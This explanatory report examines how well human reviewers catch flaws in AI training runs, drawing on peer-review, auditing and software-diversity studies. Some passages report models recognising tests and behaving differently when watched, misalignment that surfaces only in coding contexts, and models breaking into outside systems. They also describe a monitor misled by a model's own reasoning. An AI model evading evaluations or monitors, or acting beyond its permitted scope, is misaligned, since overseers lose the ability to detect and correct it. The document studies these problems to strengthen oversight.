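Priming affects code review as well. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs, in some cases starting from a review written by ChatGPT. Those who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it identified and mostly looked at the places it mentioned. They found no more high-severity problems than reviewers who started without one. A team's summary could have the same effect on a research lead, who might thoroughly examine the risks it lists and never look for others.

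### A research lead approves a configuration

A run's configuration is the set of files and settings that determine what the model trains on, how graders score it, which tools it can use and how long the run lasts. Suppose the team behind the imagined software model tells its research lead, in a one-page summary, that the graders see only the finished program, but one setting also sends them the model's chain of thought. OpenAI made this kind of mistake without noticing.

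The lead knows the team, and the team believes its summary is accurate. If the lead asks whether the graders see the chain of thought, the team will say no. This check is primed by the team's account, so the lead's signature adds little to the team's own belief. For an independent check, the lead could open several of the records the graders received in a trial run and see what they contain before reading the team's description.

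The invented numbers used earlier to estimate how often a gate stops a flaw can show how much this matters. There, a flaw showed in the evidence with probability 0.7, and the gate stopped about 27% of flaws overall. Suppose that half of the visible flaws disappear when the team condenses the evidence into a page, but that the lead's experience raises the chance of noticing a visible flaw from 0.6 to 0.9. Then the gate stops

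0.35 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.2016,

or about 20%. An experienced lead who reads only the summary would do worse than a less knowledgeable reviewer who reads the evidence. If the lead reads the full evidence, the figure is about 40%.

None of these experiments involved a training run, so their percentages don't apply to one. Their findings about how people read are the most likely to hold. A research lead can be misled by a colleague's answer or miss an unfamiliar danger, just as nurses and programmers can. Reviewing a training run is probably harder because there is more to check. Braz and colleagues' participants had all they needed in 140 lines, whereas the effect of one setting in a configuration may depend on code in dozens of other files.

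Other differences favour the research lead. Nurses check medicines many times a day, often between interruptions, and the check can become a ritual. A lead approves large runs much less often and can take several days, question the team or order another test. But flaws may be rarer in real runs than in experiments. The 2026 nursing trial had 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses. Someone who expects an error in every other case is probably more alert than a lead who has approved 20 good runs in a row.

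The studies also provide little evidence about the effect of a supervisor's stake in the project. The nurses, doctors and programmers had little to gain from overlooking a mistake, but a research lead may have promised senior management the model by a certain date.

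## How much more does a second reviewer find?

Two reviewers who each catch half of the serious problems will usually catch fewer than three quarters of them together. To reach three quarters, the second reviewer would have to find half of what the first missed, and a problem that gets past one person is often hard for the next person too.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what share of problems reviewers catch by planting the problems themselves. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference to how many weaknesses they found, and neither did hiding who had written the paper.

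*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial at the BMJ, another medical journal. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers and sent the papers, several months apart, to about 600 reviewers. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which means they missed about 70%.

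These counts may slightly understate what the reviewers could find, because some may have stopped looking once they had enough reason to reject the paper. Even among reviewers without extra training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, which was the right verdict. But a training run may have only one serious flaw, and a reviewer who misses it has no other reason to object. If a run has nine flaws and the team fixes only the three that a reviewer found, the other six remain.

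Training helped for a while. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop and another received a package to study at home. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the home-study group 3.14, and untrained reviewers 2.13. About six months after the training, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

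Adding a second reviewer might catch more errors than giving one reviewer a day of training. Two people who each find 2.58 of nine errors would find about 4.4 between them if they worked separately and every error were equally hard to spot. But some errors were easier to spot than others. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers identified it, about twice the average rate for major errors. Two reviewers would often both catch this error and both miss a more obscure one, so their combined total would be below 4.4.

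### Two committees, one paper

Outside such experiments, nobody has a list of the errors to check a review against, but researchers can still test whether a second group would reach the same decision. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has tried this twice. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about 10% of submitted papers to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling the committees that anyone else was reviewing the same papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

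| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers got in because of which committee read them. This doesn't mean that half of the decisions were wrong. When committee leaders looked back at split decisions from 2021, 48% of their responses described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The conference judged the flaws in four papers to be fatal and rejected them, even though one committee had accepted them.

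When two committees disagree on a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so a 23% disagreement rate would mean that they were wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. The error rate could be higher, because committees that agree may both be wrong. Two safety reviewers who have agreed on every run for a year may be excellent, or they may both miss the same problems.

NeurIPS reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is closer to safety review than judging a paper's importance is. In 2021 one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The second set therefore raised the number of flagged papers from 23 to 42.

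The small overlap suggests that many concerns went unnoticed by both sets. The second set flagged three of the first set's 23 papers, or 13%. If it caught the same 13% of all the papers that deserved a flag, its 22 flags imply about 169 such papers, of which both sets missed 127. This estimate assumes that every flag was justified, and it would be too high if some were mistaken. It also assumes that the concerns one committee noticed were no easier than average for the other to notice. If both tended to notice the same obvious concerns, the number they missed would be higher.

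### Why reviewers miss the same problems

Software engineers sometimes try to make a system reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) explains that this approach depends on the versions failing independently. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a statistical model of what happens when they don't. Similarly, a second reviewer finds less if they tend to miss the same problems as the first.

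Let *t* be the probability that a reviewer misses a particular problem. It is close to 0 for an obvious problem and close to 1 for one that almost nobody would notice. If two similar reviewers work separately, the probability that both miss the problem is *t*². The share of all problems that both miss is the average of *t*² over the problems, written E[*t*²].

The variance of *t* measures how much the difficulty varies from one problem to another. By definition,

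Var(*t*) = E[*t*²] − (E[*t*])²,

and therefore

E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*).

Multiplying the reviewers' average miss rates gives (E[*t*])², which leaves out the variance. The variance is positive unless every problem is equally hard, so this estimate is too optimistic whenever difficulty varies. This happens even if the reviewers are careful and never talk to each other.

Suppose that half of the problems are easy, with *t* = 0.1, and half are hard, with *t* = 0.9. One reviewer misses 50% on average. Two reviewers both miss

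0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.005 + 0.405 = 0.41,

or 41%, where simple multiplication would give 25%. Of 100 problems, the first reviewer misses 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones. Most of what is left for the second reviewer is hard, so they find only 9 of the remaining 50.

| Separate reviewers | Missed by all if every problem has *t* = 0.5 | Missed by all if half have *t* = 0.1 and half *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
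| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

A company would need 4 reviewers to bring the share of problems they all miss below 10% if the problems were equally hard, and 16 if the problems were split in this way.

The calculation assumes that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop a run. Under that rule, each extra reviewer can also stop a safe run. If two reviewers each wrongly object to one safe run in ten, they could together hold up almost one in five. The calculation also assumes that people work just as hard when someone else is checking too, but the nurses in the double-checking trial did not.

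#### Knight and Leveson's test

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. If researchers know how often each program fails, they can calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance, and compare this with how often they do. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson found the failures were not independent. Eckhardt and Lee's theory offers the explanation that some inputs are hard for every program, however separately the programmers worked.

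*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar test of 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The researchers ran them on a million inputs, and most of the programs never failed. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 115 inputs. This happened on 429, or 3.7 times as many. That is still fewer than one input in 2,000, so separate versions can be valuable even when their failures overlap. But multiplying their failure rates can underestimate how often they fail together.

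### When everyone reads the same report

Reviewers of a training run may also rely on the same evidence. If a flaw doesn't show in the evaluation report, *t* is 1 for everyone who relies on that report, and adding readers doesn't help.

With the earlier invented probabilities of 0.7 that a flaw shows in the evidence and 0.6 that a reviewer then notices it, one reviewer notices 42% of all flaws. If two reviewers read the same report, at least one of them notices 59% of flaws. With five reviewers this rises to 69%, just under the 70% of flaws that show in the report. If each reviewer instead had a separate source of evidence with its own 0.7 chance of showing the flaw, two reviewers would notice 66%, a modest improvement, and five would notice 93%, a large one.

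*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a project that analysed a catalogue of satellites and calculated its results in two ways that were meant to check each other. Both calculations used the same list of definitions for the catalogue's status codes, so comparing them could not reveal that some of the definitions were wrong. The researchers took a second look only because the results "felt thin", and they found the errors by going back to the source, including its page defining each code.

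#### What an evaluation report can miss

Alignment tests are especially likely to leave gaps. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes them as "still nascent". They have to establish whether a model would misbehave if it had the opportunity, which is much harder than measuring what it can do.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are also getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour accordingly. It cites *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, published by Anthropic researchers in August 2026, as the source for a recent result in which standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from models trained to be misaligned. If the tests can't separate the two kinds of model, a reviewer who sees only the test results can't either, however expert or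 independent.

A model can also pass because the test doesn't include the situation in which it misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with a misaligned version of GPT-4.1. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model gave no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation. It still showed substantial misalignment when its instructions placed it in a coding context.

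In a similar case outside the laboratory, Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, and the company later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Any number of reviewers could therefore have read the audit without learning how the models would behave in that situation.

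The 93% figure for five reviewers with separate evidence may be too high, because it treats the five sources as independent. If all five are tests, a model that recognises tests may behave well in every one. At least some of the evidence should therefore come from other sources, such as records of what the model did during training or internal use.

### Which differences between reviewers help

If two reviewers are good at different things, they can do better than simple multiplication suggests. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be their probabilities of missing the same problem. The share of problems that both miss is then

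E[*t*₁*t*₂] = E[*t*₁] × E[*t*₂] + Cov(*t*₁, *t*₂).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same problems tend to be hard for both reviewers. It is negative if each tends to find easy what the other finds hard. Suppose that half of a run's possible flaws concern the grader and half concern the sandbox. A specialist in reward design misses 10% of the grader flaws and 90% of the sandbox flaws, and a security specialist does the reverse. Each misses 50% alone, just like the reviewers in the earlier example, but together they miss only

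0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09,

or 9%. Two reward specialists would miss 41%.

Real specialists are unlikely to complement each other this neatly, but some evidence suggests that expertise matters. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* reports a randomised trial in which adding a methodological expert to the reviewers improved the final quality of papers. Giving reviewers a checklist had no significant effect, although the researchers couldn't tell whether reviewers had used it properly. The trial measured the quality of the papers, not the number of errors caught, so it is only indirect evidence for adding a specialist. The code review experiment also suggests that expertise matters, since a second developer with the same background would probably also have missed the unfamiliar flaw. Sending every reviewer on the same course could improve each of them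 but still leave them with the same weaknesses.

A second review can help if it uses a different method from the first, especially when the first is easy to fool. After the break-ins, Anthropic tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught them. One set of monitors, which read the models' chains of thought, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which block dangerous requests and actions, would have stopped the incident. Two monitors that both relied on the model's explanation might well have made the same mistake. Because these tests used known incidents, they don't show how the safeguards would handle new ones.

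Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier reasoning and actions. The copies were much more likely than the original to identify the systems as real. The earlier context may have affected the original much as priming affects a human checker.

Giving a second reviewer different data probably helps most, because no method or expertise can reveal a flaw that the evidence doesn't contain. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which the models had internet access. Staff discovered that set while assembling transcripts for METR, and in it they found a fourth incident, from January 2026. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. A second reviewer who read only the results of the first search could not have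 found the fourth incident.

There is still little direct evidence about how much each kind of difference between reviewers reduces the number of flaws they all miss. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) distinguishes between differences in model, context, criteria and responsibility among software checkers, and leaves open which of these prevents the checkers from failing together. AI companies could investigate this by planting known flaws in practice safety cases and recording which ones each reviewer misses. Pistillo and colleagues propose a related measure for decisions that companies reserve for people: the share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents that the human approvers reject.

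In the invented run, a second careful reader would probably have repeated many of the first critic's objections, but a security specialist with permission to attack the package cache could have found out whether it was safe.

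## Does it help to pick the reviewer at random?

A reviewer may let a flawed run through because they lack the knowledge, time or evidence to see the flaw. They may also see it but keep quiet, perhaps because they are friends with the team or hope it will be equally lenient with their own project. Picking reviewers at random mainly helps with the second problem, because it prevents a team from choosing a lenient reviewer. It does little to help a reviewer who can't see the flaw.

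The invented numbers used earlier show how much this could matter. The gate stopped about 27% of flaws when a reviewer who noticed one raised it with probability 0.8. If the team picks a friend who would raise it with probability 0.3, the gate stops

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.1008,

or about 10%. A reviewer with no reason at all to keep quiet would bring the figure to 34%. The two problems do overlap a little, because someone who would prefer not to find a flaw may not look very hard.

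### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most detailed evidence comes from pollution audits of factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must have an auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which some plants could no longer choose their auditor.

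The audit rules already included safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could stay with one plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But an auditor who reported high pollution could still lose the client. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

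The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
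- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. For fine particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants to be within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

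The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't simply come from more honest firms joining.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

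#### How much was due to the lottery?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so we don't know how much of the effect came from random assignment.

They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, auditors known for leniency keep getting work, which weakens the effect of the repeated readings. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, an auditor may skip them no matter who assigned the auditor.

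Some separate evidence suggests that the other parts of the new system helped. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else could have contributed. There is more tentative evidence that audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old system. An AI company that introduced only a lottery could not assume that it would get the same results.

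### Italian town auditors

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of random selection. Until 2011, mayors could choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. A new law replaced this choice with a random draw. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each town switched only when its current auditor's term ended, whereas the law's other provisions took effect everywhere at once. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that hadn't yet.

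Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that assigning auditors at random broke their connections with mayors. Towns with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and paid off more debt, mainly because they became better at raising taxes. The effects were larger where the auditor had been most likely to side with the mayor before the reform. This is what one would expect if random assignment worked by removing bias, but healthier budgets are only indirect evidence that auditors reported more problems.

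The effects were also larger when the auditor had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off between bias and information. A mayor might choose a friend, but might also choose someone who knows the town's finances well, and a lottery prevents the mayor from doing either.

### Random audits are a different idea

Chance can determine whether anyone checks a project, as in a random audit, or who checks it, as in random assignment. The new system in Gujarat used random audits as well as random assignment, since the colleges repeated only a random sample of readings.

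Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of making an audit more likely without changing the auditor. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, a randomly selected group of villages learned that the agency would definitely audit theirs.

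Engineers estimated how much money had disappeared by digging samples from the finished roads and calculating what the materials and labour should have cost. In villages without the extra audits, about 28% of the reported road spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to cause the reduction, since villages that auditors visited during construction did not do significantly better than those they visited only afterwards.

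Almost 20% of the money was still missing even when officials knew an audit was coming. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which rarely proves theft. Officials also gave more of the construction jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not check for this. A training team that knows which documents a reviewer will read could similarly perfect those documents and skip steps elsewhere.

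An AI company could pick reviewers at random for every large run and have a separate group repeat one in five of the reviews, also chosen at random. If someone improperly approved five runs, there would be a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance that the group would repeat at least one of those reviews.

### Keeping most of the expertise

A simple lottery ignores who is best qualified. Scientific conferences limit this loss with software that typically scores how well each reviewer suits each paper and finds the assignment with the highest total score. Reviewers can raise their own score for a paper by bidding for it, so a dishonest reviewer can bid for a friend's paper to praise it or a rival's to get it rejected.

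Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, propose a cap on the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. Let *S*(*r*, *p*) be the score for reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and let *F*(*r*, *p*) be the probability of assigning that reviewer to that paper. The software chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected total score,

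Σ *S*(*r*, *p*) × *F*(*r*, *p*), added up over all pairs,

under three conditions:

- 0 ≤ *F*(*r*, *p*) ≤ *Q*(*r*, *p*) for every pair, where *Q* is a cap of at most 1 that the organisers set.
- For each reviewer, the probabilities add up to at most *k*, the largest number of papers one person should review.
- For each paper, the probabilities add up to exactly *ℓ*, the number of reviewers it needs.

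The organisers can set a lower cap for a reviewer who has worked with the author. The software then turns the probabilities into an assignment by making random adjustments that raise some and lower others, until every reviewer-paper pair is at 0 or 1. The adjustments preserve each pair's overall chance of being assigned and never give a reviewer too many papers. If the software drew each pair separately, one paper might get five reviewers and another none.

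Suppose a training run needs one reviewer and the three candidates score 10, 8 and 3. Without a cap on each candidate's chance of selection, the method always picks the first. With a cap of 50%, it picks the first or the second with equal probability, for an expected score of 9, or 90% of the maximum. A simple lottery among all three would average 7.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, an AI conference, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. With every cap at 50%, the method kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. It could also keep close associates, such as colleagues from the same institution, from reviewing the same paper. This restriction did not lower the score further when the researchers divided the reviewers into groups of 15 to represent such associates.

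In a simulation, a reviewer who was only the eighth-best match for a paper could guarantee being assigned it under the standard method by bidding for it and against every other paper. The cap limited that reviewer's chance to 50%. Nobody can measure how much manipulation the cap would prevent at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers are manipulating their assignments. The cap also doesn't stop an author and a reviewer from making a deal after the draw. The scores measure how well a reviewer suits a paper, so a loss of 9.2% doesn't mean reviewers would find 9.2% fewer errors.

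### Drawing two reviewers for a training run

Random assignment of reviewers is still a proposal for AI companies. None of the procedures at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind described earlier includes random selection, and it is unclear who picks the critic at OpenAI.

Suppose that 12 employees are qualified to review the imagined software model's run. Four of them worked on it, so the company excludes them. Three of the remaining eight are lenient, meaning that they would approve the run even if they noticed a serious flaw. If the company draws two reviewers by lot, the probability that both are lenient is

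3/8 × 2/7 = 6/56,

or about 11%. A team that knows its colleagues and chooses its own reviewers can make it certain.

This benefit depends on each reviewer being able to stop the run alone. If both had to object, one lenient reviewer would be enough to let a flawed run through, and the draw would include at least one in 64% of cases. The 11% chance of drawing two lenient reviewers is for a single run. Over ten runs with the same pool, the chance of this happening at least once is 68%, so repeating some reviews would still be worthwhile.

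The team could weaken the lottery if it had a say in the result. If it could strike two names from the list without giving a reason, it could remove two of the strict reviewers, which would raise the probability of drawing two lenient ones to 3/6 × 2/5 = 20%. Allowing objections only for a stated conflict of interest would be safer. Someone outside the team should also make and record the draw, so that the team can't keep redrawing until it likes the result.

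An honest manager who knows the staff could do better than a lottery by choosing the two strictest experts. A lottery helps when the company can't be sure the person choosing is honest, or when that person wants the run to start on time.

A random draw can also produce two honest reviewers who don't understand the main danger. Suppose only two of the eight reviewers know much about sandbox security. A simple draw misses both of them with probability 6/8 × 5/7, or 54%. The company could instead draw one reviewer from the two security specialists and the other from the remaining six. If one of the specialists and two of the others are lenient, the chance that both chosen reviewers are lenient is 1/2 × 2/6, or about 17%. This is somewhat higher than with a simple draw, but it ensures that one reviewer understands the sandbox, which would be a reasonable tradeoff if an undetected flaw could do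 the most harm there.

Practice safety cases with planted flaws, suggested earlier for comparing reviewers, could also show the effect of picking reviewers at random, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't. The company could let teams choose the reviewers for half of the cases and pick them at random for the rest. If nothing else differed, the gap in reported flaws between the two halves would measure that effect.

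### Small pools, secrecy, workload and retaliation

Eight specialists at one company probably know each other well, and someone who reviews a team this month may need its approval next month. The company could exclude such pairs by setting their caps to zero. But each exclusion makes the draw easier to predict. If only three candidates remain for two places, anyone the team guesses has a two-thirds chance of being picked. A lottery also can't remove an interest that everyone in the pool shares, such as company stock. Adding outside experts would help with both problems, although it matters who pays them.

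Secrecy makes it harder to enlarge the pool. A company may not want people picked at random to learn about its training methods or security weaknesses. It could vet a pool of reviewers in advance and let the ones it draws at random examine the evidence only on the company's own computers.

Reviewing also takes time away from other work. If a company has 24 large runs a year and draws two reviewers for each from a pool of eight, each person in the pool does an average of six reviews a year, or six weeks of work at a week per review. The company can limit the number of reviews per person, as the conference method does with *k*, and count them as part of the job. Reviewers spend some of that time learning how a team's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client. A company could likewise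 draw reviewers for a series of related runs, then replace them with a new draw before they become too close to the team.

A strict reviewer may suffer for it later if someone on the team influences their promotion. The lottery protects the reviewer a little, because nobody can accuse them of volunteering to block the run. Hiding reviewers' names would protect them more. Jecmen and colleagues designed their method partly for this purpose, so that even someone with all the scores and the software can't be certain who reviewed a paper. In a pool of eight, however, a detailed question about the package cache could easily reveal who asked it.

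Olken's experiment suggests that it matters who runs an anonymous channel. Some villagers received forms on which they could comment on the road project without giving their names. On average the forms had little effect on how much money went missing, but they reduced it in some cases when schools distributed them, which prevented village leaders from directing the forms to their supporters. An AI company could similarly have someone outside the training team's management collect reviewers' comments. If it can't keep the reviewers anonymous, it can at least make sure nobody responsible for the run decides their pay or promotion.

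## What do deadlines and the volume of AI work do to review?

Reviewers need enough time to find a flaw and enough authority to delay a run because of it, and launch dates can reduce both. AI agents create a different problem by producing far more work than a company's staff could read.

### Shorter tests

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o so that the company could launch it in May. The tests for catastrophic risks took one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team said a week was enough but admitted that the schedule had been tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

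The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is plausible for tests with a fixed list of questions, which finish sooner on more computers, but less so for expert testing, in which a person has to study one result before deciding what to try next.

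The position in 2026 is more mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic argued that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. But two OpenAI employees say executives told them in the same year that tests had to go ahead quickly so that models could come out on time.

Business Standard reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that staff at both companies doubted whether they could safely release their most capable internal models. Some questioned whether the companies should train even more capable ones before safety methods improve. If AI does more of the development, the next model will be ready sooner, and researchers may have less time to evaluate it even if no one decides to cut testing.

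### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, after three and a half years in which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", which the Indian Express describes as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson blamed a culture of extreme confidence, in which people assume they can solve problems as they arise.

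He also thought that OpenAI lacked expertise that other industries have had to develop. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. In passages quoted by thezvi, he argues that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. His remark about colleagues rests on memory rather than a survey of staff, but he worked on 12 launches and was well placed to notice who took part in them.

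Robinson also demanded new science before companies build significantly more capable models. He thinks nobody knows how to align AI models, however much money and effort a company spends. If he is right, longer testing periods would help reviewers carry out the checks they already understand, but a reviewer with six months and no reliable test for misalignment could still approve a misaligned model.

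OpenAI answered that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. Mint reported that OpenAI was also working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, but only if OpenAI chooses people who have it.

Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He argued that safety practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents. thezvi disagreed that the need for better practices was new, and doubted that even the culture Robinson wanted would be enough for AI systems far more capable than people.

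The essay also revived an argument about iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from experience, but he objects when they release a model with flaws they already know about, since this speeds up the release without teaching them much. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to develop much further, iterative deployment is how people will have found out. Roon's argument works best for harm that a company can reverse, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, and is much weaker for break-ins during training.

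Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers mentioned earlier. Mint reported that OpenAI dismissed them for policy violations involving sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

### When rivals don't wait

If every AI company delayed its next model by six weeks, each would lose some sales, but none would fall behind the others. A company that delays alone loses the same sales and may also lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they took different positions on pausing.

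The loss may be larger if AI models help build their successors. A company that gets such a model first can use it to develop the next one sooner, so a few weeks' lead could grow. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

The earlier threshold for stopping a run, C / (C + H), shows how this affects a decision. Suppose that the harm H is 100 and that the loss from delay C is 1 if rivals also delay but 4 if they don't. The threshold is then about 1% if rivals delay and 3.8% if they don't. A leader who thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw would stop the run if rivals were stopping too, but would otherwise let it go ahead, even though the run is equally dangerous in both cases.

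Competition has influenced what companies promise. Anthropic's commitment to pause now depends on what its rivals do, and The State of AI reports that the company declined to commit to stopping alone because this would mainly change who leads. Competition may also have affected testing. The Financial Times linked OpenAI's shorter tests to pressure to keep its competitive edge, though its sources were anonymous. None of these accounts identifies a training run that a company approved because a rival was going ahead.

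OpenAI's pause in August is some evidence that a company can resist the pressure, since Anthropic had just argued that its own most capable models didn't need a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, so rushing can also hurt a company's ability to compete. But he expected the length and quality of such efforts to depend partly on the market. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, wrote that a company needs enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a delay of any fixed length. A company following her advice would set the standard first and postpone the launch if it needed more time to meet it.

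### The work that AI agents have taken over

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research divide the work that companies hand over to AI agents into execution, review and decision-making. Execution is the research itself, such as writing code or preparing training data. Review means checking other agents' work for mistakes and harmful behaviour. Decision-making includes choosing which experiments to run and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run.

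Agents already do most of the execution. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

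Faster execution puts more pressure on review. Suppose a project used to take eight weeks to build and two to review. If agents build it eight times as fast, building takes one week and review still takes two. Halving the review would have shortened the original project by 10%, but it would shorten the faster one by a third. A manager in a hurry would therefore want to cut the review.

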